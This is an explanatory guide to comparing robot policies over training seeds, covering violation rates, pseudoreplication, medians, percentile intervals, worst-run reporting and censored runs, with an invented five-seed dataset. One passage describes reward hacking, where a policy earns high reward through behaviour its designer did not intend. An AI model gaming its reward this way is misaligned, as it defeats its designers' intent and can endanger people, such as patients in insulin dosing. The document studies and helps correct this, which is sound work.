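# Comparing robot policies across training runs: medians, percentile intervals and paired bootstrap tests

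## Robot policies, training seeds and the data a comparison produces

A robot policy is a controller learned from data. Many times a second, it uses the robot's observations, such as camera images and joint angles, to choose the robot's next action. Researchers mostly train policies by imitation learning or reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, a neural network learns to copy a human operator's demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts it to make actions that lead to reward more likely. Both methods use random numbers, so repeating the training gives a different policy, and sometimes a much worse one. Researchers who want to show that one training method beats another therefore have to train several policies with each method and compare the two groups. They usually do this with medians, percentile intervals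 and the paired bootstrap, a method for assessing a difference by resampling the data at random.

### Episodes and violations

A training run is one complete training of a policy by one method. An episode is one test of the final policy after training. The robot begins in some starting state, and the policy controls it until the robot finishes the task or time runs out.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, had policies fly a simulated quadrotor through a vertical loop beneath a ceiling at 3 metres. The target loop peaks at 3.5 metres, so a policy that follows it exactly breaks the height limit. An episode lasts about two seconds and counts as safe only if the quadrotor stays under the ceiling at every step. The ceiling is a safety constraint, a condition the robot has to meet throughout the episode. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues,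 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, uses several other kinds: hazards to avoid, speed limits, boundaries, and limbs that must not touch the ground.

The violation rate is the share of episodes in which the policy breaks a stated constraint. It does not measure the size of the breach. In the quadrotor tests, one method's worst breach was 4 millimetres and another's was 2.41 metres, but an episode with either breach counts as one violation.

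Definitions of safety also vary between papers. Tomilin and colleagues add up a cost during each episode and call a policy safe when its average over 128 test episodes is below 25, so a policy can pass and still run into hazards occasionally. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) judges each episode separately, counting a violation when the cost exceeds 25 and a catastrophe when it exceeds 100. Violation rates from two papers are comparable only if both use the same constraint and threshold.

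A safety method is a training technique or a runtime filter meant to lower the violation rate. If a policy runs with a filter, the policy under test has to include it. The method of Yun and colleagues passes every action through a layer that replaces it, where necessary, with the closest action that still leaves the quadrotor a safe way back. One of their policies stayed under the ceiling in all 1,000 test episodes with this layer on, but the same network crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 with the layer off.

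### Why two runs of one method differ

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists the usual causes of variation between training runs. The network starts from random weights. During reinforcement learning, the policy explores by trying random actions. Those actions determine which situations it meets next, so an early random choice can influence everything it learns later. The algorithm feeds the data to the network in small batches in random order. The simulator also draws random numbers to set starting positions or disturbances.

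A training seed is the number that starts a training run's random number generator. The same seed gives the same sequence of random numbers, but it does not guarantee the same policy. The order in which graphics processors add numbers can change from run to run, which slightly changes the rounding error, and training can amplify the difference. Bista therefore advises judging reproducibility statistically as well as bit by bit.

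How much a seed controls depends on the method. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) trained several kinds of policy to make a low-cost robot arm put a green ball in a basket. For policies trained from scratch, the seed set the initial weights. For SmolVLA, which other researchers had already trained on data from many robots, it set only the order of the data and the noise, but results still varied widely. With 50 demonstrations, four SmolVLA runs that differed only in their seed succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of ten episodes. With 200 demonstrations, the scores were 1, 3, 4 and 7, and the arm never started moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 episodes respectively. In the demonstrations, the operator typically waited almost three seconds before moving, and Cowling suspects that randomness in training determines how strongly each policy learns to wait.

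Ten episodes give only a rough measurement, so not all of this spread comes from training. When Cowling tested the same policy twice, the two scores differed by 2 out of ten on average, and he estimates that chance cannot easily explain a gap of about six or more. The gap between 3 and 9 just reaches that threshold. The failures to start, which range from 0 to 8, are stronger evidence that the seeds differ. Two other kinds of policy in the study showed no clear difference between seeds, though a study of this size could have detected only a large one.

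On physical hardware, training runs can also vary for reasons that no seed controls, such as friction and wear. *SEVI* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a real robot to plug in a USB connector, and repeated each method in three separate three-hour sessions. The new method caused 15 ± 4 unsafe events per session (mean ± standard deviation), and the older one caused 35 ± 3. These counts measure how dangerous it was to train on the robot, not the violation rate of the finished policy.

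The best-known demonstration that seeds alone can mislead comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017). The researchers ran Trust Region Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with identical settings but different seeds. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. A t-test, a common test for a difference between two averages, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. If the groups had been labeled as two different algorithms, most readers would have accepted that one was better. However, the test covers the whole course of training and does not compare the final policies. There are also 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so the experiment shows that such a gap can arise but not how often it does.

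Newer methods have the same problem. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which trains robots with a recovery controller that can step in, reached its target reward on HalfCheetah with only 3 of 10 seeds. In the quadrotor experiment of Yun and colleagues, the established method Constrained Policy Optimization kept 70% of its episodes safe over ten training seeds, but at least one of the ten policies went above the ceiling in every test episode.

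### Training seeds and evaluation seeds

Testing also uses random numbers. An evaluation seed is the number that fixes the starting state and random events of one test episode. In Cowling's experiment, ten placements of the balls on the table partly served this purpose. A random number generator produced them once, and he tested every policy on the same ten. The training seeds, numbered 0 to 3, determined which policy he tested on them. He would have learned more about the seed-0 policy by testing it on a hundred more placements, but to see what else the recipe can produce, he would have had to train with a fifth seed.

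*Reverse to Advance* (2026) makes the same distinction using three training runs on a cylinder pick-and-place task. The runs ended at 85%, 82.5% and 92.5% success, each measured over 40 test episodes. The spread in success rates reflects both training variability and testing noise. A confidence interval computed from one policy's 40 episodes covers only the testing noise.

A result "over three seeds" may refer to either kind of seed. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) evaluates released robot policies with run seeds 1, 7 and 42, which set the simulator's resets, the order of the tasks and the policy's random sampling. It warns that such a seed is "neither an episode index nor a training seed". The standard deviation it reports over the three runs would be the same whether the developers had trained the policy once or picked the best of twenty training runs.

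Using the same evaluation seeds does not guarantee the same starting states or the same results. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* reports that Bullet Safety-Gym, a simulator for safe reinforcement learning, does not reproduce starting states from the evaluation seeds it receives, so episode 17 of one policy does not correspond to episode 17 of another. *WorldToken* (2026) tested each of 50 policies three times on the same 1,150 episodes with the same seeds. The highest and lowest success rates still differed by 1.4 percentage points for a typical policy and by 4.1 in the worst case.

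### The protocol in outline

A comparison between a safety method and a baseline, the method it is supposed to improve on, runs roughly as follows.

1. Train each method several times, changing only the training seed. Recent papers range from three runs per method to fifty.
2. Test each policy on many episodes and record its violation rate. This takes a rule, set beforehand, for which saved version of the network counts as the final policy. Cowling always took the last one. Yun and colleagues ran short tests of ten episodes during training and kept one version per seed.
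3. Summarise each method's runs by their median and by percentiles that describe the spread.
4. Resample: draw new datasets from the observed results, with replacement, and recompute the summary on each, which gives an interval for it.
5. Subtract the baseline's result from the safety method's wherever the two share a source of randomness, and test whether these paired differences could plausibly be chance.
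6. State a claim no wider than the runs, tasks and constraints behind it.

There is no single standard for these steps, and papers combine them differently. *Same Label, Different Interface* (2026) follows the list fairly closely. It treats each trained policy as one observation, shows all ten results for each condition, and puts a bootstrap interval around the difference between medians. It does not pair the runs, because its conditions reused the seed labels 0 to 9, but reusing the labels did not make them share random numbers. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trains every variant on the same 50 seeds, pairs the runs by seed, and reports the mean of the paired differences rather than the median. *PAVE* (2026) also treats the training seed as the unit of observation. It uses five seeds in simulation and reports a mean and standard deviation.

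Other papers resample test episodes but not training runs. *Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics* (2026) draws 200 or 400 matched episodes with replacement, repeats this 4,000 times, and calls a difference significant when the interval excludes zero. *PonderPounce-WM* (2026) uses a similar method with 800 test slots and notes that its intervals "do not cover training seeds". *GreenWAM* (2026) resamples tasks and then pairs of episodes within them, and its intervals do not cover training seeds either. *CriticHack* (2026) resamples both training runs and evaluation seeds, with five runs for each reward function and 512 evaluation seeds shared by all the runs.

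All of these procedures can produce a 95% bootstrap interval, but the interval's meaning depends on what the researchers resample. Resampling episodes shows how precisely they measured the policies they already had. Only resampling runs indicates how the method might perform if someone trained it again.

### A small invented dataset

The numbers below are invented and small enough to check by hand. The setup is realistic, since Yun and colleagues also trained every method on a common set of seeds. They used ten seeds and tested each policy on 1,000 episodes.

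This comparison has two methods, a baseline and a safety method, and five training seeds. Training each method once with each seed produces ten policies, and each policy runs through 1,000 test episodes. The raw record therefore has 10,000 lines, each with the method, the training seed, the evaluation seed, and a 1 if the robot broke the constraint or a 0 if it did not. That record is worth keeping. *Same Label, Different Interface* kept only one score per policy, so its intervals could not include the uncertainty from individual episodes.

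Averaging the ones and zeros for each policy gives its violation rate:

| Training seed | Baseline: violation rate (%) | Safety method: violation rate (%) | Paired difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | −4 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 | −6 |
| 4 | 11 | 10 | −1 |
| 5 | 28 | 30 | +2 |

In the first row, the baseline policy broke the constraint in 120 of its 1,000 episodes and the safety method's policy in 80. The paired difference is the safety method's rate minus the baseline's, so a negative difference means the safety method's policy broke the constraint less often. The mean of the five differences is (−4 − 2 − 6 − 1 + 2) / 5 = −2.2 percentage points.

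## What counts as one independent observation

The invented comparison contains 10,000 episodes, ten policies and five training seeds. Any of these numbers could be taken as the sample size, and the choice affects how much confidence to place in the average difference of −2.2 percentage points. The sample size should be the number of units of replication, meaning whatever the researchers repeated independently, and the right unit depends on the question.

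### Questions about policies and questions about methods

Suppose a company has the two policies trained with seed 1 and wants to install the safer one. Both policies are fixed, so only the test episodes involve chance, and each episode counts as one observation. The violation rates are 12% and 8%, a difference of 4 points. The standard error of this difference (the typical size of its chance error) is about 1.3 points, so the gap is good evidence that the safety method's policy is safer. For seed 5, the gap is 2 points in the other direction with a standard error of 2.0, so the company would need more episodes to tell which policy is safer.

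The answer to the company's question applies to particular policies that have already been trained. A developer who plans to train a new policy needs to know whether the safety method tends to produce safer policies than the baseline. For the developer, each training run is one independent observation, and the dataset has five runs per method.

The same data can clearly answer one question but not the other. If we treat only the episodes as random, the average difference of −2.2 points has a standard error of 0.7, which puts it more than three standard errors from zero. These five safety-method policies are almost certainly safer, on average, than these five baseline policies. If we treat training as random too, we have only the five paired differences as evidence. Their spread gives a standard error of 1.4, so the average is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, and a sixth seed could easily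 turn out like the fifth.

### Pseudoreplication

Using n = 10,000 to answer the method-level question is pseudoreplication, which means counting dependent observations as independent. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a simulated network that carries a million packets. If all the packets come from one run with one seed, the researcher has observed one experimental unit a million times, and a standard error based on a million observations is far too small.

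Episodes of one robot policy depend on each other because the same network controls the robot in all of them. The seed-5 baseline policy broke the constraint in 280 episodes, but these all came from one bad training run. Krishnamachari recommends reducing each independent run to one number, such as its violation rate, and calculating the statistics from those numbers.

### The variance of an average over runs

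A short derivation shows how much pseudoreplication matters. Let p be the true violation rate of one trained policy, the rate it would show after unlimited testing. Each training run gives a new p. Let μ be the mean and B the variance of p over all the policies the method could produce. B is the between-run variance.

Testing a policy on a finite number of episodes adds further error to its measured violation rate. If each episode has probability p of containing a violation, its outcome has variance p(1 − p), and the rate measured over N independent episodes has variance p(1 − p)/N. Let W, the within-run variance, be the average of p(1 − p) over the policies the method could produce.

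By the law of total variance, the measured rate of one newly trained policy has variance B + W/N. Averaging over m independent runs divides this by m:

variance of the average = B/m + W/(mN)

The number of episodes appears only in the second term. Even with unlimited testing, B/m remains, and only more training runs can reduce it.

A pooled analysis treats all mN episodes as independent draws with violation probability μ, so it assumes a variance of μ(1 − μ)/(mN), which equals (B + W)/(mN). The analysis should divide B by m, not by mN. The true variance is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times the assumed variance, where ρ = B/(B + W) is the share of the variance in single-episode outcomes that comes from differences between training runs.

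In the invented data, the five baseline rates (12, 9, 15, 11 and 28%) have a variance of 57.5 squared percentage points. Testing noise accounts for about 1.2 of that, leaving roughly 56.3 for B. The baseline's average of 15% therefore has a standard error of 3.4 points. The pooled analysis gives a standard error of 0.5 points, which corresponds to a variance about 45 times too small. The 5,000 baseline episodes tell us about as much about the method as 110 episodes that each came from a separately trained policy.

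With the same estimates of B and W, other designs would give these standard errors:

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error of the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 3.39 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 3.36 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 2.42 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 1.17 |

Testing ten times as much barely helps here, but doubling the number of training runs helps considerably, even with half the testing per run. However, the estimate of B is uncertain, since dropping seed 5 would reduce the variance of the baseline rates from 57.5 to 6.25.

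Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured these components. He trained networks with and without memory to find an object in a small grid world, using 30 seeds for each kind, and then tested every final policy three more times. Testing noise made up 25% of the seed-to-seed variance in the gap between the two networks' success rates. Detecting a true gap of 5 points would take 43 paired seeds with one evaluation per run, and would still take 36 with three.

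By contrast, testing noise accounted for about 76% of the variance in the yes-or-no verdict on whether a run had "acquired" the task. New random numbers changed that verdict for 8 of the 30 networks with memory, so extra testing helped a great deal. A safety verdict with a pass mark, like that of Tomilin and colleagues, could have the same weakness when a policy is close to the mark.

The formula also assumes that each policy is tested on its own random episodes. If all policies are tested on the same scenes, an unusually easy set raises all their scores, and averaging over more runs does not remove that error. The error largely cancels when comparing two methods on the same scenes, but it still affects estimates of performance on new scenes. With Reveron-Fonseca's 64 test maps, adding more training seeds could never have established the memory-free network's success rate on new maps to within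 5 points.

### Hard cases

**Five checkpoints of one run** count as one observation of the method. A checkpoint is a saved version of the network. Checkpoints from the same run share their initial weights and much of their training history, so an early accident can affect all of them. They can still be used to show how the violation rate changed during that run. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), a study of language-model agents, applies the same rule to interrupted training: segments that resume from a saved state are "not additional seeds or independent replicates".

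**Fine-tuning one pretrained model with five seeds** gives five observations of the fine-tuning and one of the pretraining. Cowling's four SmolVLA runs at each number of demonstrations, for example, all started from the same released model. Such runs can support a claim that a fine-tuning method makes this pretrained model safer, but they can't show how the method would work on another one, because in this case B contains no variation from pretraining.

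Testing one policy on three robots gives one observation for a claim about the training method, but three for a claim about how the policy behaves on other robots of the same type, however many episodes each robot completes. If five policies each run on the same three robots, the experiment has fifteen policy-robot combinations but only five training runs and three robots.

Ten evaluation seeds run on one policy give one independent observation of the method, even if a paper reports them as "ten seeds". *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) derives the same two-part variance formula as above, but uses "seeds" to mean test configurations.

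A single table can mix results from training seeds and simulator seeds. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports traffic-control results over "five matched runs" for every method. According to the paper, the learned methods have five training seeds, while the fixed controllers vary only in the simulator's seeds. The standard deviation of traffic throughput is 49 for a fixed feedback controller and 181 for end-to-end reinforcement learning. The first figure reflects only randomness in the simulator, while the second also includes differences between five trained policies.

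Sometimes even an episode is too small to count as one independent observation. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory benchmark, a robot does one job after another without a reset, so each job depends on the state left by earlier jobs. *HolidayFactory 1.0* therefore recommends treating the whole test session as one observation or modeling the dependence between jobs.

### Intervals over episodes in two robot papers

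*Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot policy that practised in simulation over several rounds. After each round, an updated policy replaced the old one only if it succeeded at least as often in a validation test. In one comparison, a language model also revised the training program between rounds, while the control kept it fixed. The researchers ran both versions with four training seeds on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten pick-and-place tasks, and tested the final policies on the same 1,000 new object placements.

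Revising the program raised the success rate by 3.60 points, with a 95% interval from 2.50 to 4.72. The researchers computed this interval by averaging over the seeds and resampling the placements 10,000 times. They describe such intervals as "conditional on the observed training seeds" and say the intervals do not fully capture the variation between training runs.

The paper's supplement reports differences of +4.7, +8.0, −0.2 and +1.9 points for the four seeds. An interval for an average doesn't have to contain the individual results, but these four vary far more than you might expect from the published interval. A standard t interval that treats them as four observations runs from about −2.1 to +9.3. The four pairs of policies do differ on average, but it is still unclear whether the language model's revisions would help in new runs.

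The paper has much stronger evidence for another result. Generating practice data with the latest policy, instead of the frozen initial one, improved success on new placements by 8.2, 7.4 and 6.3 points in three runs on LIBERO-Goal, a second set of tasks. A t interval across these runs goes from about 4.9 to 9.7. Wang and colleagues also note that this change helped in all 12 seed-level comparisons, but those comparisons come from six pairs of training runs, each tested in two ways, so they are not 12 independent observations.

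The paper also compares a longer version of the practice loop with conventional reinforcement learning. It discloses that the researchers excluded one of three seeds because its success during practice fell from 58% to 10% within two rounds. For the other two, it reports an advantage of 7.6 points with an interval from 5.6 to 9.6. The individual advantages were 10.6 and 4.5 points, both outside the interval. A developer who used the method would also have to allow for runs like the excluded one, and an interval over test episodes doesn't measure how often they occur.

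*PonderPounce-WM* has less evidence, because the variants it compares most closely have one training run each. It tests whether a robot policy improves when part of the network also learns to predict what the camera will see. The benchmark has 16 tabletop tasks with 50 episodes each. The researchers tested every policy three times on these 800 episodes, averaged the three results for each episode, and resampled the episodes 2,000 times. The best variant beat a control without the prediction training by 7.42 points (interval 4.75 to 10.21), and a variant that passed its predictive signals directly to the action model by 3.42 points (1.08 to 5.92).

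The four variants with prediction training share a single training seed, and repeating the tests does not add training runs. Despite the paper's caveat about training seeds, its conclusion that predictive supervision "helps" is a claim about the method.

*HIVE-Bench* (2026), another benchmark, gives a rough sense of the risk. It trained robot policies with four visual encoders, using three training seeds for each, and averaged each policy's success over three evaluation seeds. The three runs with the most variable encoder scored 28.2, 32.3 and 29.1%, a sample standard deviation of 2.1 points. If the PonderPounce-WM variants varied that much, the difference between two runs of the same variant would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. A gap of 3.4 points would then be unsurprising, but a gap of 7.4 would be unusual.

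### When retraining is too expensive

Many robotics researchers cannot afford to repeat their training runs. Each run of PonderPounce-WM used 32 H100 GPUs, and pretraining a large robot model costs much more. If every paper needed five or ten full training runs, only a few laboratories could publish results on the largest policies.

Researchers can compare two policies that were each trained once, as long as they limit the claim to those two policies. For example, "This policy, trained once, broke the height limit in fewer of 1,000 test episodes than that policy, also trained once" needs no further training runs. This may be exactly what a buyer wants to know, since the buyer will install that policy and not another one from the same recipe. A claim about the method, such as "Our method reduces violations", needs several training runs. As a compromise, researchers can repeat only the stage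 that takes less compute, such as fine-tuning, and limit the claim to that stage.

Some researchers hope to avoid extra runs by showing that results within one run are stable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, accepts a single seed when evidence from within the trial shows that variation between seeds must be small. It allows this for measurements such as training speed but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy. The same caution should apply to violation rates because one run provides only one value of p, and testing that run more cannot produce an estimate of B.

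Training runs can also score alike on one measure but behave very differently. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), four SmolVLA runs trained on the same 200 demonstrations had errors within about 1% of each other when predicting the operator's actions in held-out data. But on the real arm, as in Cowling's tests, some rarely started moving and one always did.

Two training runs can have similar success rates even when the seed matters. *WorldToken* trained two policies for each of 25 combinations of dataset and network size. The median gap between the two success rates was 1.74% of their average, but the largest was nearly 25%. A researcher who had trained only one typical pair would have little reason to expect a gap that large.

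## The median and percentiles of a set of training runs

If each training run counts as one observation, the invented dataset has five violation rates per method. From lowest to highest, the baseline's rates are 9, 11, 12, 15 and 28%, and the safety method's are 7, 8, 9, 10 and 30%. A paper can print all ten numbers, but a comparison usually also needs a summary of each method's rates. The safety method looks better than the baseline on some summaries and worse on others.

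### Mean, median, percentile and interquartile mean

The mean violation rate is 15% for the baseline and 12.8% for the safety method. If a company trained a separate policy for each of a hundred robots and gave them all the same amount of work, it could estimate the fleet's total violations from the mean. One bad run can raise the mean a lot. For example, seed 5 contributes 28 of the 75 percentage points in the baseline's sum.

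The median is the middle value when the runs are sorted, or the average of the two middle values if there is an even number of runs. Here it is 12% for the baseline and 9% for the safety method. The median describes a typical run, since a new policy is as likely to fall above a method's true median as below it.

A percentile extends the same idea to other positions in the order. About 95% of the runs should lie below the 95th percentile, but five runs cannot be split that way, so software interpolates between two of them. The most common rule, the default in the Python library NumPy, sorts the n runs and computes a position for the q-th percentile:

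h = 1 + (n − 1) × q/100

If h is a whole number, the percentile is the value of the run in that position. Otherwise it lies between the values of two neighbouring runs, at the fraction given by the decimal part of h. For the 95th percentile of five runs, h = 4.8, so the baseline's value is four fifths of the way from 15% to 28%, or 25.4%. For the 5th percentile, h = 1.2, which gives 9.4%. The safety method's 95th and 5th percentiles are 26.0% and 7.2%.

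The interquartile mean leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) drop n/4 of n runs from each end, rounded down. With five runs, they drop one from each end, so the baseline's interquartile mean is (11 + 12 + 15)/3 = 12.7%, and the safety method's is (8 + 9 + 10)/3 = 9%. With three runs, the rule drops none, so the result is the ordinary mean.

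| Summary | Baseline (%) | Safety method (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.0 | 12.8 | −2.2 |
| Median | 12.0 | 9.0 | −3.0 |
| Interquartile mean | 12.7 | 9.0 | −3.7 |
| 5th percentile | 9.4 | 7.2 | −2.2 |
| 95th percentile | 25.4 | 26.0 | +0.6 |
| Worst run | 28.0 | 30.0 | +2.0 |

The median falls by a quarter, but the worst run gets slightly worse. That change could easily be testing noise, since the gap between the two seed-5 policies has a standard error of 2 points. Still, these runs give no evidence that the safety method prevents the kind of bad run the baseline had.

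The medians differ by −3, but the median of the paired differences (−4, −2, −6, −1 and +2) is −2. Subtracting the means always gives the same result as averaging the paired differences, here −2.2. With medians, the two results can even have opposite signs. Suppose three baseline runs have violation rates of 10, 20 and 30%, and the safety method's runs with the same seeds have 19, 21 and 5%. The median falls from 20 to 19, yet the median paired difference is +1, because the violation rate rose for two of the three seeds. A paper therefore has to state whether it reports the difference between the medians or the median of the paired differences.

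### Percentile ranges and percentile intervals

A paper might summarise the safety method as "9% [7.2, 26.0]", where the brackets contain a percentile range, which describes how much the runs differ. In another paper, the same brackets could contain a percentile interval, which describes uncertainty about the median. The ends of this interval are percentiles of the medians from many resampled datasets.

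As the number of runs grows, a percentile range settles at the true spread of the method's policies, while a percentile interval normally shrinks towards zero width. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running experiments, illustrates this with 50 runs of DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a simple task called Mountain Car. The confidence interval for the mean is narrow although individual runs differ widely, so a reader who mistook the interval for the spread would think the algorithm far more consistent than it is. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) also warn against using confidence intervals to measure how much runs vary, in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*.

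Shaded bands in graphs cause the same confusion. In *SafeExplorer*, the bands around the learning curves run from the lowest seed's result to the highest, but other plots show 95% confidence intervals. The captions identify each type. *CriticHack* plots the average of its five runs with an interval in one figure and the individual runs in another.

With few runs, a percentile range can also seem to cover more of the runs than it does. The baseline's 5th to 95th percentile range, 9.4 to 25.4%, leaves out two of its five runs, including the one at 28%. Under the usual interpolation rule, the 95th percentile of five runs is below the worst run unless the two worst are tied, and with 21 or more runs the worst run doesn't affect the percentile. Another common rule rounds the required rank up and takes the run at that rank, which would give 28% here, so the paper should state which rule it uses.

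Future runs may also fall outside the range of the observed runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests tolerance intervals, which widen the observed range to allow for the small sample. Five runs leave little room for widening, because even the full range from worst to best has only about an 8% chance of covering 90% of the policies the method could produce. Raising that chance to 95% takes 46 runs.

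### Why researchers use the median

The median works well when the results are skewed or form two groups, as they often do in reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues note that training runs often split into those that have barely improved and those that have learned the task. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* shows a similar pattern in 1,000 DQN runs on Mountain Car, where most runs scored about −450 and a smaller group scored about −250. The mean was about −425, which describes neither group well.

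The median also limits the effect of a single broken run. If the safety method's worst violation rate were 100% instead of 30%, its mean would rise from 12.8% to 26.8%, but its median would still be 9%. Real results can be just as lopsided. In the *SafeExplorer* experiments, one of the older methods had 1,298 ± 2,492 falls during training on HalfCheetah (mean ± standard deviation over ten seeds). The number of falls cannot be negative, so a few runs must account for much of that mean.

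This robustness comes with a loss of precision. If violation rates followed a normal distribution, the median would need about 57% more runs than the mean to be equally precise in large samples. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), recommend the interquartile mean as a compromise. They artificially raised one algorithm's scores on a benchmark of 26 Atari games and checked how many runs it took to detect the improvement. With the median, it took about 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement, while the interquartile mean required far fewer.

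Their median differs from the one in the robot example because they average each game's score over the runs and then take the median across games. They object that zero scores on nearly half the games would not change this median, and the same arithmetic applies to runs. Even if the safety method's two worst policies broke the constraint in every episode, its median would still be 9%.

A median can also jump when the results form two groups. In one *Same Label, Different Interface* experiment, a simulated arm had to insert a peg into a hole. With a filter that smoothed their commands, all ten policies succeeded in at least half of their tests. Without it, four did, but the median success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%. Anyone who saw only the medians would conclude that training without the filter never works. The paper avoids this by showing every policy's result and counting the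 policies that succeed at least half the time.

### When the bad run is the finding

Whether a bad run matters depends on what happens to the policy. If a developer tests every policy thoroughly and discards the bad ones, a failed run wastes only the time needed to train another. The median, or even the best run, may then be a reasonable guide to what the developer will install. But a developer who can train only one policy has to use it however it turns out, and ordinary tests may miss the situations in which a policy is dangerous. In those cases, the method's safety depends partly on how often training fails, which the median may not show at all.

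*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* found rare but catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment it tested. In Lunar Lander, for example, some policies flew away from the landing site. The paper warns against choosing the interquartile mean just because it needs fewer runs, since the runs it removes may be the important ones.

The Hatgis-Kessell study concerns reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward by doing something its designer did not want. The researchers developed a way to correct a faulty reward function using preferences between pairs of behaviours, and tested it on four simulated problems, including insulin dosing and traffic control. Their main results were means over three seeds. To check that these results weren't due to chance, they trained six more seeds per method. They reported interquartile means over all nine because the results were heavy-tailed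 or had two peaks in several settings.

With nine seeds, the interquartile mean drops the two best and two worst scores and averages the middle five. By this measure, the new method significantly beat every alternative at some stage of training in three of the four problems, which is good evidence that its middling runs are better. But the interquartile mean would be the same whether the two worst policies gave patients dangerous doses of insulin or were only slightly worse than the others. The main graph also doesn't show how bad the worst runs are, because it counts any score below −1 as −1, on a scale where 0 is the score of a simple reference policy. The paper's appendix gives the means without this cut-off.

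A summary of a set of runs cannot show a failure that did not occur in any of them. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* reports that about 5% of DQN runs on a task called PuddleWorld go badly, so ten runs have a 60% chance of including no bad ones. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained 250 DQN policies per setting and found long tails of poor runs in some settings. It concludes that a researcher using three seeds would most likely report the average of the good runs and miss the instability.

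### Every run, the worst run and the worst fraction

With up to about thirty runs per method, researchers can plot every run as a dot beside the median. This takes little space and lets readers see whether the runs form two groups or include an extreme one.

Researchers can also count the runs that exceed a threshold set in advance. In the invented data, one of each method's five policies had a violation rate above 20%. This count describes the result better than the drop in the median, although five runs are too few to estimate precisely how often a method produces such a policy.

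The worst run is worth reporting on its own line in the results, with two precautions. First, the worst of five runs can't be fairly compared with the worst of thirty, because more runs give more chances for something to go wrong. If 10% of a method's runs go badly, five runs have a 41% chance of including at least one bad run, and thirty have a 96% chance. Second, the worst measured failure rate tends to be somewhat too high, because the policy that produced it may have been unlucky in its tests. Testing that policy again on new episodes corrects this.

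The mean of the worst fraction of runs depends less on any single run. Chan and colleagues borrow this measure from finance, where it is called conditional value at risk. They apply it to the final performance of all training runs and also report the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Across several simulated control tasks and 60 Atari games, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

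These measures can also give conflicting results. The interquartile range of the invented violation rates falls from 4 points for the baseline to 2 for the safety method, which makes the safety method look more consistent, but the distance from best to worst run grows from 19 to 23 points. The worst fifth is a single run, and its rate rises from 28 to 30%. The mean of the worst two fifths falls from 21.5 to 20%, so researchers who choose the fraction after seeing the results can make either method look better.

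The worst fraction can be taken over runs or over episodes, and the two measure different things. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) measures the spread across training runs with the interquartile range, but one of its risk measures averages the worst test episodes of a fixed policy. That average can show that a policy occasionally does something terrible, but not how likely the next training run is to produce a bad policy.

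### Runs that never succeed

Some studies measure how long training takes to reach a target, such as a collision rate of zero. If a run stops before reaching the target, statisticians call its time to target censored, because it is known only to be longer than the run.

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that the policy could not observe. One version of the reward penalised the arm for coming close to a pillar. The ablated version removed that penalty and penalised only collisions. Hao trained 30 seeds with each version and tested them on 20 goals every 15,000 training steps. The result for each seed was the first test from which the collision rate stayed at zero until training ended at 150,000 steps.

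All 30 runs with the proximity penalty reached zero collisions, in a median of 15,000 steps. Of the 30 ablated runs, 21 did so, in a median of 120,000 steps, and the other nine were still colliding at the end. Hao also reports the median over all 30 ablated runs, which is 127,500 steps. This number is exact because the median of 30 runs is the average of the 15th and 16th fastest, and the nine unfinished runs come last whatever their eventual times. Calculating the mean would require those times.

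Dropping the failed runs therefore makes the ablated method look 7,500 steps faster, which is too small a change to affect the outcome of the comparison. Reporting "120,000 steps" without mentioning that 30% of the runs failed would be a more serious omission. Even a successful run may have produced a policy that sometimes collides, since a policy that collides in 5% of episodes has a 36% chance of completing 20 tests without a collision.

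Once more than half the runs fail, the median is censored. Hao repeated the experiment using 20 seeds and policies that could observe the pillars. Without the proximity penalty, 15 of the 20 runs were still colliding at the end, so we know only that the median exceeds 150,000 steps. A median over the five successful runs would describe only a minority of the runs.

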